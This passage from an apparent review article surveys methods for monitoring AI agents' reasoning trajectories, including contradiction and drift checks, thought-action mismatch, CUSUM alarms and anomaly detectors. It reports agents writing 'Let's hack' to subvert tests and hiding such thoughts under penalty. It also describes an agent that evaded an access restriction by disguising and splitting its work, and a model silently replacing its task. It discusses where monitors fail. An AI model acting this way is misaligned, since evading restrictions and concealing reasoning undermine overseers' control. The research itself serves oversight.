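The comparison that takes the least compute embeds both passages, as *Recursive Governance* does, and measures the cosine distance between the vectors. This distance mostly reflects subject matter. "The leap-year rule is correct" and "The leap-year rule is not correct" tend to get similar vectors because they are about the same thing. "I'll correct the rule" and "Now I'll run the tests" are further apart, although the second follows naturally from the first. An embedding score can therefore miss a contradiction and flag routine progress.

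A language model acting as a judge can look for contradictions directly. *AbductionBench* (2026) prompts the judge to mark a step if a later step contradicts it and the evaluated model never acknowledges the conflict. If the evaluated model openly corrects itself, the judge treats this as backtracking and doesn't mark the step. The honest change from leap years to time zones would therefore pass. But the judge has to read everything after a step before it can rule on that step, so a live monitor would have to wait, or issue alarms and later withdraw them.

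*Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a procedure that breaks reasoning into single statements and sorts them into facts, inferences, rules and remarks about structure. A model then checks each statement in order against the original question and a list of the statements it has already verified. For an agent, the procedure would also need a way to remove statements from the list when new evidence overturns them.

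Checking each step against the whole history takes many more comparisons than checking it against the previous step. A run of 40 steps has 39 pairs of neighbouring steps but 780 possible pairs. If a judge wrongly reported a contradiction in 0.1% of pairs, and its errors were independent, it would raise a false alarm in about 4% of harmless runs when comparing neighbours and about 54% when comparing every pair. Giving the judge the whole history at once avoids these pairwise comparisons, but judges lose accuracy in long contexts.

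### Changes of course in ordinary work

Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) measured how often ordinary coding agents change direction in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*. They took 40 runs from each of three agents and labelled the relations between neighbouring steps by hand. A thought is a divergence if it turns to something different from the previous thought, and a contradiction if it conflicts with the previous thought. They also labelled whether each action matched the thought before it. The table gives the percentage of pairs with each label, in successful and failing runs.

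| Agent | Divergence, successful | Divergence, failing | Contradiction, successful | Contradiction, failing | Action mismatch, successful | Action mismatch, failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepairAgent | 4.2 | 6.6 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| OpenHands | 5.9 | 8.3 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| AutoCodeRover | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.8 |

Divergence is nearly useless as an alarm here. It occurred in 37 of RepairAgent's 40 runs and 34 of OpenHands's. Ten of the RepairAgent runs succeeded, so at least seven successful runs contained it. In one example from Bouzenia and Pradel, an agent that has been looking for a bug announces that it will now suggest a fix. In another case, OpenHands spent six steps reading the same part of a program, and changing course to reproduce the reported problem broke the loop.

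Contradictions are much rarer, but they were no more common in RepairAgent's failing runs than in its successful ones. Some are plain mistakes, as when RepairAgent, running on the old model GPT-3.5, stated at one step that its fix had passed all the tests and at the next that the bug was still there. Others are corrections, as in the example Bouzenia and Pradel use to define the label, where an agent blames one function and then, citing an error trace, blames another. They also labeled the runs only as successes or failures, so their data give a rough idea of the false alarms to expect but no evidence about deception.

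An agent can also break a commitment without ever contradicting it. Kawada (2026), in *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning*, separated the two failures with 816 scheduling, seating and logic puzzles in which the user adds constraints turn by turn. A ledger $L_t$ holds the constraints accepted so far, and $\Phi(A_t)$ is the answer at turn $t$ written as constraints. A solver then distinguishes two cases:

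$$\text{contradiction: } L_t \text{ has no solution}, \qquad \text{drift: } L_t \text{ has a solution, but } L_t \cup \Phi(A_t) \text{ has none.}$$

A ledger contains a contradiction if, for example, it requires both that Bob works on Tuesday and that he doesn't. Drift is when the answer departs from the ledger, such as by putting Bob on Tuesday when the ledger says only that he is not. Kawada had four models retry their wrong answers with feedback on what had failed, including the smallest set of conflicting constraints, and 98% to 100% of the remaining errors were drift. The feedback was designed to remove contradictions, so drift's share would probably be lower without it. Still, a monitor that checked only whether the ledger was consistent would have missed almost every remaining error, because finding them requires comparing the ledger with the model's answer.

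### Whether the action matches the words

Mismatches between thought and action look more promising as a monitoring signal in Bouzenia and Pradel's results. Twelve of RepairAgent's 30 failing runs had at least one mismatch, compared with one of its ten successful runs. Part of this gap comes from run length, since failing runs averaged 40 steps and successful ones 22. At a constant rate of 0.8% per step, about 27% of 40-step runs and 16% of 22-step runs would have at least one mismatch.

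The measured mismatch rate also depends heavily on how the monitor extracts the agent's intention from its text. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had language models play poker and compared their stated decisions with their moves. A simple program that searched the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise" found a mismatch in 26.4% of decisions for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 22.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When the models had to state their decision on a separate labelled line, the rates fell to 0.7% and 1.8%. The program had often picked up a move that the model mentioned and then rejected. If mismatches were independent, even a rate of 0.7% per step would trigger at least one alarm in about a quarter of 40-step runs.

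Wang also found inconsistencies within the reasoning itself. In one hand, Haiku estimated its chance of winning at 42% and the break-even chance at 16.7%, and restated its rule to raise if the first exceeded the second by more than five percentage points. It then decided to call because the hand was only marginally strong. Haiku misapplied its own rule in this way in 13.9% of decisions, and in 6.8% when told to apply the rule mechanically. Nearly all of these errors were on the cautious side. These inconsistencies are real, but a monitor looking for deception would have to ignore them.

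Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) ran the most direct test of a mismatch alarm in *Drive the Thoughts*. They studied Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model that writes a short explanation, such as "nudge left" to avoid a trash bin, and then plans the car's path for the next 6.4 seconds. They collected 150 explanations with their planned paths and judged 100 explanations reliable, meaning accurate about the scene, safe and coherent. In 26 of those 100 cases, the planned path didn't match the stated manoeuvre.

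Their best monitor, which used Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, caught 21 of the 26 mismatches and raised 4 false alarms on the 74 consistent plans (5.4%). The same judge caught 18 mismatches and raised 15 false alarms when it had only the path's raw coordinates. The improvement came from giving the judge the path's position relative to the lane. In one case, the model wrote that it would nudge left, but its path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading. The road curved to the right, and the car had moved left relative to the lane. A coding monitor could make the same kind of error if it saw a command but not the state of the files that the command changed.

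A mismatch also doesn't always mean that the plan is unsafe. Of the monitor's 25 alarms, 7 were for unsafe plans and 18 were for safe ones. As a safety alarm, it therefore detected 7 of the 9 unsafe plans, with a false-alarm rate of 20% per plan. The two it missed matched their explanations. The model makes ten plans a second, so even a 5.4% false-alarm rate would mean a false alarm about every two seconds while plans matched their explanations, unless the errors came in clusters. Yu and colleagues chose scenes for variety, so rates on ordinary roads may differ.

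For language-model agents, Rafi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FALAT*, use the match between intention, action and result as one of several clues to where a failed run went wrong. Their system first works out how the task should have gone, from the question, the available tools and the wrong final answer, without reading the steps in between. It then marks step $i$ as a candidate if at least one of three conditions holds:

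$$\mathcal{C} = \{\, i \mid \delta_i^{(r)} \lor \delta_i^{(p)} \lor \delta_i^{(e)} = 1 \,\}.$$

Here $\delta_i^{(r)}$ is 1 if the step contributed to the outcome, $\delta_i^{(p)}$ is 1 if it conflicts with the expected course, and $\delta_i^{(e)}$ is 1 if the stated reasoning, the executed action and the observed output are inconsistent. Calling a tool that doesn't suit the stated intention would meet the last condition, as would continuing after an empty search result as if it had contained something. FALAT then traces which candidates' errors spread to later steps and checks whether correcting a candidate would have made the run succeed.

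At best, FALAT identified the decisive step in 46.0% of 126 runs by automatically assembled teams of agents and 29.1% of 58 runs by hand-built teams. An earlier method, CHIEF, reached at most 37.3% and 17.0%. Accepting answers within five steps of the decisive one raised FALAT's figure for the hand-built teams to 53.4%. All 184 runs had failed, so the false-alarm rate on harmless runs couldn't be measured. Rafi and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed, but they didn't test the mismatch condition this way, so how much it helps can't be determined from the results.

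### Whether the reasoning still serves the task

A judge can check for a change of goal by rating how well the agent's current reasoning fits the user's request, say from 1 to 5. The rating at each step is a level score, and a fall from 5 to 2 between steps is a shift. This check is the most likely to expose the agent whose goal was always to make the tests pass, because the request doesn't change with the agent's reasoning.

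The judge does need to see the original request, however. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes a Claude model whose reasoning looked responsible but had replaced the assigned task with a safety evaluation. Someone reading the reasoning without the original instruction couldn't have noticed the substitution. GPT-4o's failure on the same kind of task would be harder to detect with this check, because its reasoning discussed the document's structure and never mentioned that it was overriding the instruction.

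The 2025 workshop paper *Towards Trajectory-Level Alignment* introduced the Intent Drift Score, which is meant to measure gradual departure from a user's intent. The score combines signals about meaning, structure and timing into a single number that a monitor can update as a conversation proceeds. On dialogue and planning benchmarks, it correlated with human ratings at more than 0.82. It also identified drift earlier than BLEU and ROUGE, two older measures that count shared words. The paper's abstract gives no false-alarm rate, and the correlation doesn't determine one, because a score can follow human ratings closely over a wide range of conversations and still put many harmless ones above the alarm threshold.

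By design, the score also moves in only one direction as turns are added. This suits drift that never reverses, but an agent that takes a detour and then returns to the task, as some do, would keep the score it built up during the detour. *Drift No More?* (2025) tracked how far language models moved from a reference model over many turns and found that the distance levelled off and that reminders of the goal reduced it. If normal drift settles at some level, a monitor can measure that level and include it in the baseline.

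When users change their minds, an agent that follows instructions has to depart from the original request, so staying consistent with that request can be a mistake. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) tested agents on conversations in which the user's intent changed along the way. The agents scored 0.469, compared with 0.734 in conversations of the same length where the user stated the final intent at the start and only confirmed it afterwards. The judge should therefore compare the agent's reasoning with the latest version of the request. It also has to recognise which messages count as a revision, because text that an attacker has planted in a web page may be worded just like one.

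### Consistent and wrong

An agent's later steps can look coherent because they all follow from an early mistake. If an agent wrongly concludes at step 3 that a bug is in a certain file, steps 4 to 40 may be sensible given that belief. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) annotated 1,794 runs of coding agents built on seven frontier models, more than 63,000 steps in all. Failures typically began within the first few steps and often stayed hidden until the agent could no longer recover. Rafi and colleagues point out that later steps can be reasonable responses to a state that an earlier error has corrupted, which is why FALAT forms its expectation of the task without reading the steps.

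An agent's stated reasoning can also match its action perfectly but misdescribe its surroundings. Of the 50 driving explanations that Yu and colleagues rejected as unreliable, 43 included claims about the scene that the camera images didn't support. In one, the car was supposed to keep its distance from a vehicle ahead, but that vehicle was in the next lane. Comparing the car's path with that explanation wouldn't show whether the explanation was true.

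The term "self-consistency" causes some confusion here because it usually refers to a method for getting more accurate answers, in which a model answers the same question several times and a program takes the most common answer. If four of five samples locate the bug in the leap-year rule, that answer is more likely to be right than one that appeared only once. Those samples all come from the same point in the task, whereas the agent sees new evidence between steps 24 and 25, so agreement between steps often isn't desirable in the same way.

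Repeated sampling can be combined with tracking how reasoning changes across steps. To detect wrong answers, *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) samples several lines of reasoning for one question and examines how each develops, on the theory that correct reasoning tends to settle while incorrect reasoning may grow more hedged or irregular. An agent monitor can instead use repeated sampling to judge whether a change between steps is meaningful. If the agent's reasoning at step 25 varies widely when it is generated five times from the same history, a large distance between the reasoning at steps 24 and 25 means little.

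### What the text leaves out

All of these checks depend on the agent writing down what matters. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested this on 12 open-weight models, using 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question once without hints and again with hints pointing to a wrong answer. If the model switched to the hinted answer, Young assumed that the hint had influenced it, and a judge read the reasoning to see whether the model had acknowledged this.

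The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of 10,276 such cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. The rate depended little on model size but heavily on the kind of hint. Models acknowledged 79.4% of the hints that claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answer key, and 77.7% of those that mentioned what the automatic grader expected, which is mildly encouraging for detecting reward hacking.

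The lowest figure, 35.5%, was for hints telling the model that it had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation. This is a particular problem for consistency monitoring because an agent can see its earlier statements throughout a run. If it tends to conform to them without admitting it, steady reasoning may partly reflect pressure to agree with itself. The experiment used single questions with made-up earlier answers, so it is unclear whether this happens over a long run.

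These percentages depend on the test and on how the responses are judged. A second way of judging the same responses gave 82.6% instead of 69.7%. For DeepSeek-R1, Young found 74.8%, while an earlier study with similar hints had found 39%. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. By a rougher keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their final answers, so a monitor that reads only the agent's messages to the user would miss most of these admissions.

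Other experiments show that stated reasoning affects agents' actions, at least in small models. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) gave agents a history in which a file was locked or unlocked, then replaced their reasoning with text written for the opposite case. The next action tended to follow the substituted reasoning, even though it conflicted with the history. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found that agents in simple grid worlds also acted on reasoning transplanted from other decisions. But in the same study, individual changes in the agents' reported beliefs did not consistently explain shifts in their preferred actions. The step-to-step hypothesis relies on that link, which was weak in this setting.

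### Monitorability as a weaker requirement

A monitor may not need an agent's complete reasoning. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang et al., 2026) explains why OpenAI measures monitorability, or how well a monitor can predict some property of an agent's behaviour from what the agent writes. In its example, a model doing long multiplication skips the line "2 × 2 = 4". The text is not entirely faithful to the computation, but a monitor that knows the same fact can still follow it. Text can also contain the relevant information but be unmonitorable if the monitor can't understand it.

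The evaluations come in three kinds, which *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) summarises. Intervention tests add an outside influence, such as a hint, and check whether the monitor can spot its effect in the reasoning. Process tests use problems whose solution requires particular steps and check whether those steps appear. Outcome-property tests ask the monitor to predict something about the final response. The main metric, as *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines it, is

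$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{detection rate} \times (1 - \text{false-alarm rate}).$$

A monitor with a 90% detection rate and a 20% false-alarm rate scores $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$. One that raises an alarm every time scores 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), OpenAI earlier found that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor. Young found no consistent relation between length and faithfulness, but faithfulness is a different measure from ease of monitoring.

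One of OpenAI's own results shows how easily noise can look like a change. During a training run, monitorability on a test of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) seemed to fall. Each problem in the test compares 30 responses with the intervention and 30 without it. If $\hat p_1$ and $\hat p_0$ are the shares of responses with the target behaviour, the estimated effect is

$$\widehat{TE} = \hat p_1 - \hat p_0.$$

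The original method kept every problem with a positive estimated effect. When the intervention has no real effect, about half the estimates are still positive by chance, so the monitor is penalised for missing sandbagging that never happened. Guan and colleagues now use 60% of the responses to decide whether an effect is real and the other 40% to compute the score. With this correction, fewer than 10% of the problems qualified from about training step 600 onwards, which was too few to report a result, and the apparent fall turned out to be an artefact.

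### OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents

Companies that already read their agents' reasoning mostly look for incriminating content. In OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), GPT-4o read the reasoning and actions of a stronger model during training and flagged attempts to subvert tests. The task was easier because the model often stated its plan outright, in phrases like "Let's hack", which are suspicious regardless of what the agent wrote a step earlier. Penalising such thoughts in training taught the model to hide them.

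A year later the company described a similar monitor for the coding agents its own staff use. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reports that the system had covered tens of millions of trajectories in five months. GPT-5.4 Thinking reads each session, including the agent's reasoning, tool calls and their outputs, within 30 minutes of its end. It looks for behaviour that conflicts with the user's intent or with company rules, assigns a severity, and sends suspicious cases to people.

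No real conversation triggered the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare cases such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 triggered moderate alerts, many because staff were testing the system. That is fewer than one in 10,000 trajectories, which human reviewers can handle. This figure doesn't measure the monitor's false-alarm rate or detection rate, because nobody knows how many of the unflagged sessions contained misbehaviour. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately, but OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet measure with confidence how much the monitor misses in real use.

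The monitor evaluates what a session contains, not how much the reasoning changes from one step to the next. For example, in one session it found, an agent received an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around the restriction, disguising suspicious content and splitting its work into small pieces that each looked harmless. It eventually switched to a method that respected the restriction. A shift score might have flagged the first attempt at evasion, but it might equally have flagged the switch to compliance.

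## Turning a series of scores into an alarm

A monitor that has computed a shift score for every step still has to decide which scores justify interrupting the agent. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, describes such an alarm as the first step $\tau$ at which some statistic $W_t$ of the scores so far exceeds a limit $b$:

$$\tau = \min\{t : W_t(x_1, \dots, x_t) > b\}.$$

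The designer sets $b$ by looking at the scores of normal runs, so the choice of baseline comes before the choice of statistic.

### What counts as normal

Earlier steps of the same run are the most convenient baseline, because they come from the same agent, tools and task. If the first ten steps of the coding run have an average shift score of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.10, a score of 0.55 at step 25 is 2.5 standard deviations above the average. With only ten values, though, the estimated standard deviation is uncertain by about a quarter. This baseline also misses an agent that has cheated since step 1. If the monitor keeps updating the average, it will miss a drift slow enough for the average to follow.

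Past runs of the same task show what usually happens at each stage, including the harmless jump when an agent stops reading and starts editing. But they exist only for tasks that recur, and someone has to check that the agent didn't cheat in them. If many of the baseline runs contain copied answers, the monitor would miss copying in new runs.

A baseline drawn from a general population of runs covers new tasks, but its scores vary much more widely. Reading a file of expected outputs may be common in programming as a whole but alarming in a particular job, where the monitor would miss it. The monitor might also flag an unusual but harmless job from start to finish. Anthropic's feature monitoring of Mythos Preview used a population baseline.

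Even closely related runs can make a poor baseline. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) calibrated a monitor on runs of one small model, Qwen2.5 7B, and applied it to another, Llama 3.1 8B, with matching tasks, tools and artificial faults. The AUROC was 0.527, and 75% of the healthy runs triggered an alarm. Recalibrating on Llama's own runs raised the AUROC to 0.885.

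The order of an agent's actions may carry over better between models. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) maps which actions can directly follow which. On a set of customer-service tasks, one map built from four models' runs completely covered the runs of each model. But such a map is permissive, and knowing whether a run stays on it is almost no help in predicting whether the run will fail. Predictions that also used how each run moved through the map averaged an AUROC of 0.877 on the model they came from and 0.786 on the others.

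### Sudden jumps and lasting changes

A fixed threshold on single scores ignores smaller changes, however long they last. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed a rule for industrial inspection that accumulates evidence instead, now called the cumulative sum or CUSUM:

$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + x_t - k), \qquad S_0 = 0.$$

Here $x_t$ is the score at step $t$, in standard deviations above the baseline average, and $S_t$ is the running sum. The alarm goes off when $S_t$ exceeds a limit $h$. Subtracting the allowance $k$ at every step keeps ordinary scores from accumulating. The sum can't fall below zero, so a long run of low scores can't hide a later change.

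Suppose an agent changes course at step 4, with $k = 0.5$ and $h = 3.5$.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score $x_t$ | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Sum $S_t$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 4.0 |

The sum exceeds 3.5 at step 6, a detection delay of two steps. A single-step threshold of 2.5 misses the change because no score is higher than 2.1. That threshold also fires on a lone spike of 3.0 in an otherwise quiet run, but the cumulative rule does not, because the sum rises only to 2.5 and then falls. A lone score above 4.0 would trigger the cumulative rule immediately.

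The value of $k$ depends on the size of change the designer wants to detect. If scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and the change raises their mean from 0 to $\delta$, the evidence for the change in one score is the log-likelihood ratio

$$\ln\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)} = \delta\left(x - \frac{\delta}{2}\right).$$

The sum of $x_t - k$ with $k = \delta/2$ is therefore proportional to the total evidence for the change. An allowance of $k = 0.5$ suits a rise of one standard deviation.

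The cumulative rule can miss a change when the score compares neighbouring explanations, because the distance between them may jump only once when the coding agent starts copying answers. If it jumps to 3.0, the sum reaches only 2.5 and doesn't trigger an alarm. If the score instead measures distance from the start of the run, and that distance rises to 3.0 and stays there, the sum reaches 5.0 at the second copying step and triggers an alarm. The cumulative rule therefore suits scores that measure distance from a fixed baseline. A purely step-to-step score needs a single-step threshold, which also fires on harmless jumps.

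### Time between false alarms and detection delay

A monitor that runs for long enough will raise a false alarm, so statisticians describe it by the average time between false alarms. A monitor with a longer average time requires more evidence for each alarm, so it takes longer to detect real changes. The table gives approximate averages for independent, normally distributed scores. The last two columns count the steps from the change up to and including the alarm.

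| Rule | Steps between false alarms | Steps to detect a rise of 1 | Steps to detect a rise of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score above 2.5 | 160 | 15 | 1.4 |
| Cumulative sum, $k = 0.5$, $h = 3.5$ | 200 | 7 | 2.0 |
| Cumulative sum, $k = 0.5$, $h = 5$ | 930 | 10 | 2.6 |

The cumulative sum with the lower limit detects a small lasting change about twice as fast as the threshold, but the threshold is slightly faster for a large jump. Raising $h$ from 3.5 to 5 makes false alarms almost five times rarer and delays detection of a small change by about three steps. Even the shortest delay in the table may be too long for an agent that can delete a database with one command.

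### How agents differ from a production line

These averages assume that scores are independent, the process runs for a long time, and its normal level stays constant, but none of these assumptions is safe for agents.

An agent's steps depend heavily on one another. Cho and colleagues measured the entropy of agents' actions, where $H$ bits means the actions are as unpredictable as a choice among $2^H$ equally likely options. For SWE-agent, a program that repairs software, knowing the previous action reduced the entropy of the next one from 2.16 to 1.06 bits, or from about 4.5 equally likely options to 2.1. Across three collections of runs, the reduction was between 51% and 68%.

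If neighbouring scores are correlated too, high ones arrive in clusters and push up the cumulative sum in harmless runs. With a correlation of $\rho$ between neighbours that fades geometrically over longer gaps, the variance of a long sum grows by a factor of about

$$\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho},$$

which is 3 for $\rho = 0.5$. One repair is to score each action by its surprise given the previous action, $-\log_2 p(a_t \mid a_{t-1})$. After an agent has read a file, an edit with probability 0.5 then scores 1 bit and a deletion with probability 0.02 scores 5.6. Xie similarly suggests watching for a change in the distribution of scores conditional on the past.

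The average time between false alarms suits a process that runs indefinitely, but an agent's run may end after 40 steps. Designers can instead record the highest value that the sum reaches in each healthy run and choose the threshold $h$ so that, say, only 5% of those runs exceed it. This sets the false-alarm rate per run and doesn't require independent steps, provided that later healthy runs resemble the recorded ones, including in length. A change near the end of a run still leaves few steps in which to accumulate evidence.

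Normal work also has phases. Cho and colleagues split runs from ten collections into early, middle and late parts and computed the entropy of the actions in each part.

| Kind of task (collection) | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair (SWE-agent) | 1.83 | 1.55 | 1.69 |
| Software repair (SWE-smith) | 2.17 | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| Telecom customer service (tau2-bench) | 1.39 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
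| Airline customer service (tau2-bench) | 2.17 | 1.82 | 1.95 |
| Retail customer service (tau2-bench) | 2.32 | 2.00 | 2.03 |
| Moving between apps (GUI-Odyssey) | 1.23 | 0.63 | 1.19 |
| Web navigation (WebArena) | 1.42 | 1.24 | 1.60 |
| Web navigation (Mind2Web) | 1.46 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| Desktop computer use (AgentNet) | 2.10 | 1.85 | 2.28 |
| Teams of agents (Who&When) | 1.41 | 0.59 | 0.68 |

Cho and colleagues point out that agents mostly narrow their repertoire over time, since variety is lower in the late part of the run than in the early part in eight of the ten collections. The table also shows that variety fell from the early to the middle part in all ten collections and rose again towards the end in nine. The data include failed runs, so not all of this variation comes from normal work. However, about three quarters of the SWE-smith runs succeeded, and that collection has one of the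 largest early drops.

A cumulative sum with only one baseline can raise a false alarm when an agent changes phase. If the normal score rises by one standard deviation when the agent moves on to testing and writing up its work, the sum grows by an average of 0.5 per step and reaches 3.5 after about seven steps, even though nothing is wrong. A separate baseline for each phase would prevent this. But the length of a live run is unknown, so the monitor has to infer the phase from recent actions. Harmful work that resembles a familiar phase would then pass as normal.

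A single-step threshold would be the better choice if failures were usually sudden. Cho and colleagues classify 97% of SWE-agent's failures (1,292 of 1,329) as sudden, but they looked for gradual failure by checking whether a run's fit to the map of permitted actions declined over time. Most runs, successful or not, fit that map almost perfectly, so few could show a gradual decline.

### A cumulative-sum monitor for failing agents

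The most direct test of Page's rule on agents is Dubey's monitor, published in August 2026. It converts each step into at least 43 numbers that describe the text, the model's confidence in its words, and facts about the action, such as the tool used and whether it returned an error. None of these numbers are explanations in the sense of attributions or features. A small network, fitted only to healthy runs, predicts the numbers for the next step, and the size of its error is the score. The monitor keeps separate cumulative sums for text, confidence and action, and raises an alarm if the largest exceeds the limit. A single average over all the numbers could hide a change confined to the four confidence measures.

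Accumulating scores helped more when a run continued for longer after the fault began. In 1,002 runs with artificial faults, Dubey found that the monitor's detection rate exceeded that of a distance measure with no memory by 9 percentage points when at most three steps followed the start of the fault, 14 points with four to eight steps, and 40 points with nine or more. On AFTraj-2K, an external collection in which 61% of failures ended within three steps of their start, the monitor still ranked failed runs above healthy ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.745. But at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms per trajectory, it detected only 4.8% of failures, about as many as random flagging would.

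Dubey's monitor detected between 66% and 86% of abrupt, artificially introduced goal changes in four of the five collections that contained them. No monitor based on the surprise of single steps detected slow drift in the goal. A cumulative sum is meant to detect small, lasting changes, but it can't if each step remains predictable from the one before, because the prediction error never rises. Only a measure of the trajectory's consistency with itself detected the drift, and only weakly. This modestly supports comparing steps with a longer record of the run.

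The cumulative rule can turn into a single-step threshold when scores vary as widely as Dubey's. They range over twelve orders of magnitude, and in the example runs the alarm came one step after the fault. A single error thousands of times larger than normal exceeds the limit immediately, so the rule no longer protects against lone spikes. Capping each score would restore that protection but delay some correct alarms.

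Much simpler checks did better than the monitor on ordinary calculation failures. The monitor caught 54% of failed runs and raised false alarms on 11 of 63 correct ones (17%). A program recomputed the agent's total from the tool results and confirmed that the agent had made every required call. It caught 96% of failed runs with no false alarms. Dubey wrote the checks after inspecting failures in those runs, but on 120 new runs they still caught 93% of failures, with no false alarms among the 64 correct runs. Such checks require a task with a known structure, and they wouldn't detect a change of motive that left the total correct.

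### Counting steps or seconds

Some monitors let old evidence fade with time instead of subtracting an allowance at each step. Modgil (2026), in *Bistable by Construction*, argues that they can't pick out moments at the pace at which agents work. One of the paper's examples adds 0.15 for each error and halves its total every 150 seconds:

$$s_t = \min\left(1,\ 2^{-\Delta t/150}\, s_{t-1} + 0.15\, e_t\right),$$

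where $\Delta t$ is the time between steps in seconds and $e_t$ is 1 if step $t$ produced an error and 0 otherwise. The alarm is on whenever $s_t$ is at least 0.7.

The same mistakes can leave the alarm permanently off or almost permanently on, depending on the agent's speed. At one step per minute, the total keeps 76% of its value between steps. Even an error at every step would raise it only towards $0.15/(1 - 0.758) = 0.62$, which is below the threshold of 0.7, so the alarm can never come on. At 1.5 seconds per step, the total keeps more than 99%, and five errors in a row are enough to pass 0.7. Once the total has reached 1, it takes about 77 seconds, or roughly 50 steps, without an error to fall below 0.7 again.

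In the main experiment, Modgil replayed 20 recorded coding runs with different intervals between steps, using a more elaborate monitor that modelled the agent's "frustration". At intervals of one second or less, the alarm came on in all 20 runs and stayed on. At 30 seconds it came on in five runs, and at 150 seconds in none. Modgil also timed five live runs of a small model and found a median interval of 1.53 seconds, which is well inside the range where the alarm gets stuck.

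A corrected version of the paper limits that last finding to the model and sessions measured. A companion study found that a production agent with frontier models worked more slowly, and in its shorter sessions the monitor gathered too little evidence to get stuck. The broader claim is also a little too strong, because the median run had four alarms at 15-second intervals. The monitor can therefore fire occasionally within some range of intervals, but a designer can't count on an agent staying in that range.

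A cumulative sum that counts steps avoids this problem, and in Modgil's test it gave the same alarms at every interval. But it wasn't selective, because Modgil used an allowance of 0.10 errors per step and the runs had error rates between 0.09 and 0.64. In a run with errors at 30% of steps, the sum grows by an average of 0.2 per step and, with no reset, the alarm stays on. The allowance has to be higher than the normal error rate.

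Letting the alarm fire only when the score rises past the threshold, and not again until the score has fallen well below it, reduced the count to between zero and three alarms per run in every condition. But in the one run with human labels, Modgil's transition rules matched only two of the nine moments when people would have intervened, and both matches came from a rule that fired almost constantly until a forced pause between alarms was added. These labels are also unreliable, since Modgil's three annotators agreed on where to intervene only slightly more often than chance.

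### Detectors trained on whole trajectories

Researchers can also have a model learn what normal trajectories look like instead of choosing a score and an alarm rule by hand. *TraceAegis* by Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) does this using logs of tool calls, including their inputs and outputs, but not the agent's reasoning. It learns from normal runs which tools follow which, and a language model summarises the conditions for each sequence. In a clinic, for example, knee or arm pain leads to an orthopaedics referral. It treats a new run as abnormal if the order of tools is unusual, or if the order is familiar but the conditions don't fit, as when foot pain leads to an ear, nose and throat referral.

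To test it, Liu, Ruan and colleagues generated abnormal runs for a clinic agent and a purchasing agent. Half contained new, malicious sequences caused by abnormal requests or tool responses, and half kept a familiar sequence with slightly altered content. They report F1, which combines the detection rate $R$ with precision $P$, the share of alarms that are correct:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

The clinic scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.97 and the purchasing scores from 0.74 to 0.94, depending on which language model the detector used. In a company's internal attack exercise, the detector found 132 of 140 deliberately disturbed sequences. The paper gives no false-alarm rate for that exercise.

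*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) takes the user's task and the text of the agent's steps as input. A recurrent network compresses the steps into 128 numbers and tries to reconstruct the steps from those numbers. Training also moves each task's representation closer to that of its own steps and away from those of other tasks' steps. The detector can therefore flag both an incoherent plan and a coherent plan for the wrong task. Advani made the anomalies by having GPT-5 insert one to three invalid steps into good trajectories. One example is a search for new apps in the middle of a telephone-contract request.

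On two roughly balanced test sets, Trajectory Guard reached F1 scores of 0.88 and 0.94. It also flagged 86% and 92% of the runs in two external collections of failures and attacks, but those collections contained no normal runs, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Its F1 fell from 0.96 on trajectories of two to five steps to 0.87 on those with eleven or more, which is discouraging for agents that work for hundreds of steps. Advani attributes the decline to compressing every trajectory, whatever its length, into 128 numbers.

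TrajAD, the detector of Liu and colleagues, uses the most input, since it reads thoughts as well as actions and observations. To create anomalies, they inserted a flawed thought, a wrong tool, a pointless loop or a signal that the task was already finished into one step of a successful run, then had a language model write the rest of the run to be consistent with the error. They paired each altered run with its original, so half of the collection was abnormal. A version trained without any runs of simulated physical tasks detected anomalies in those tasks almost as well as one trained with them (F1 scores of 83.1% and 83.8%), but it was much worse at locating the error (38.3% compared with 52.5%).

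That test shows that the detector can handle an unfamiliar domain, but the detector could still have learned to recognise generated endings as well as mistakes. The same procedure produced the anomalies in every domain, and a language model wrote the end of each abnormal run but not of its normal counterpart. Trajectory Guard's tests carry a similar risk because they use inserted steps.

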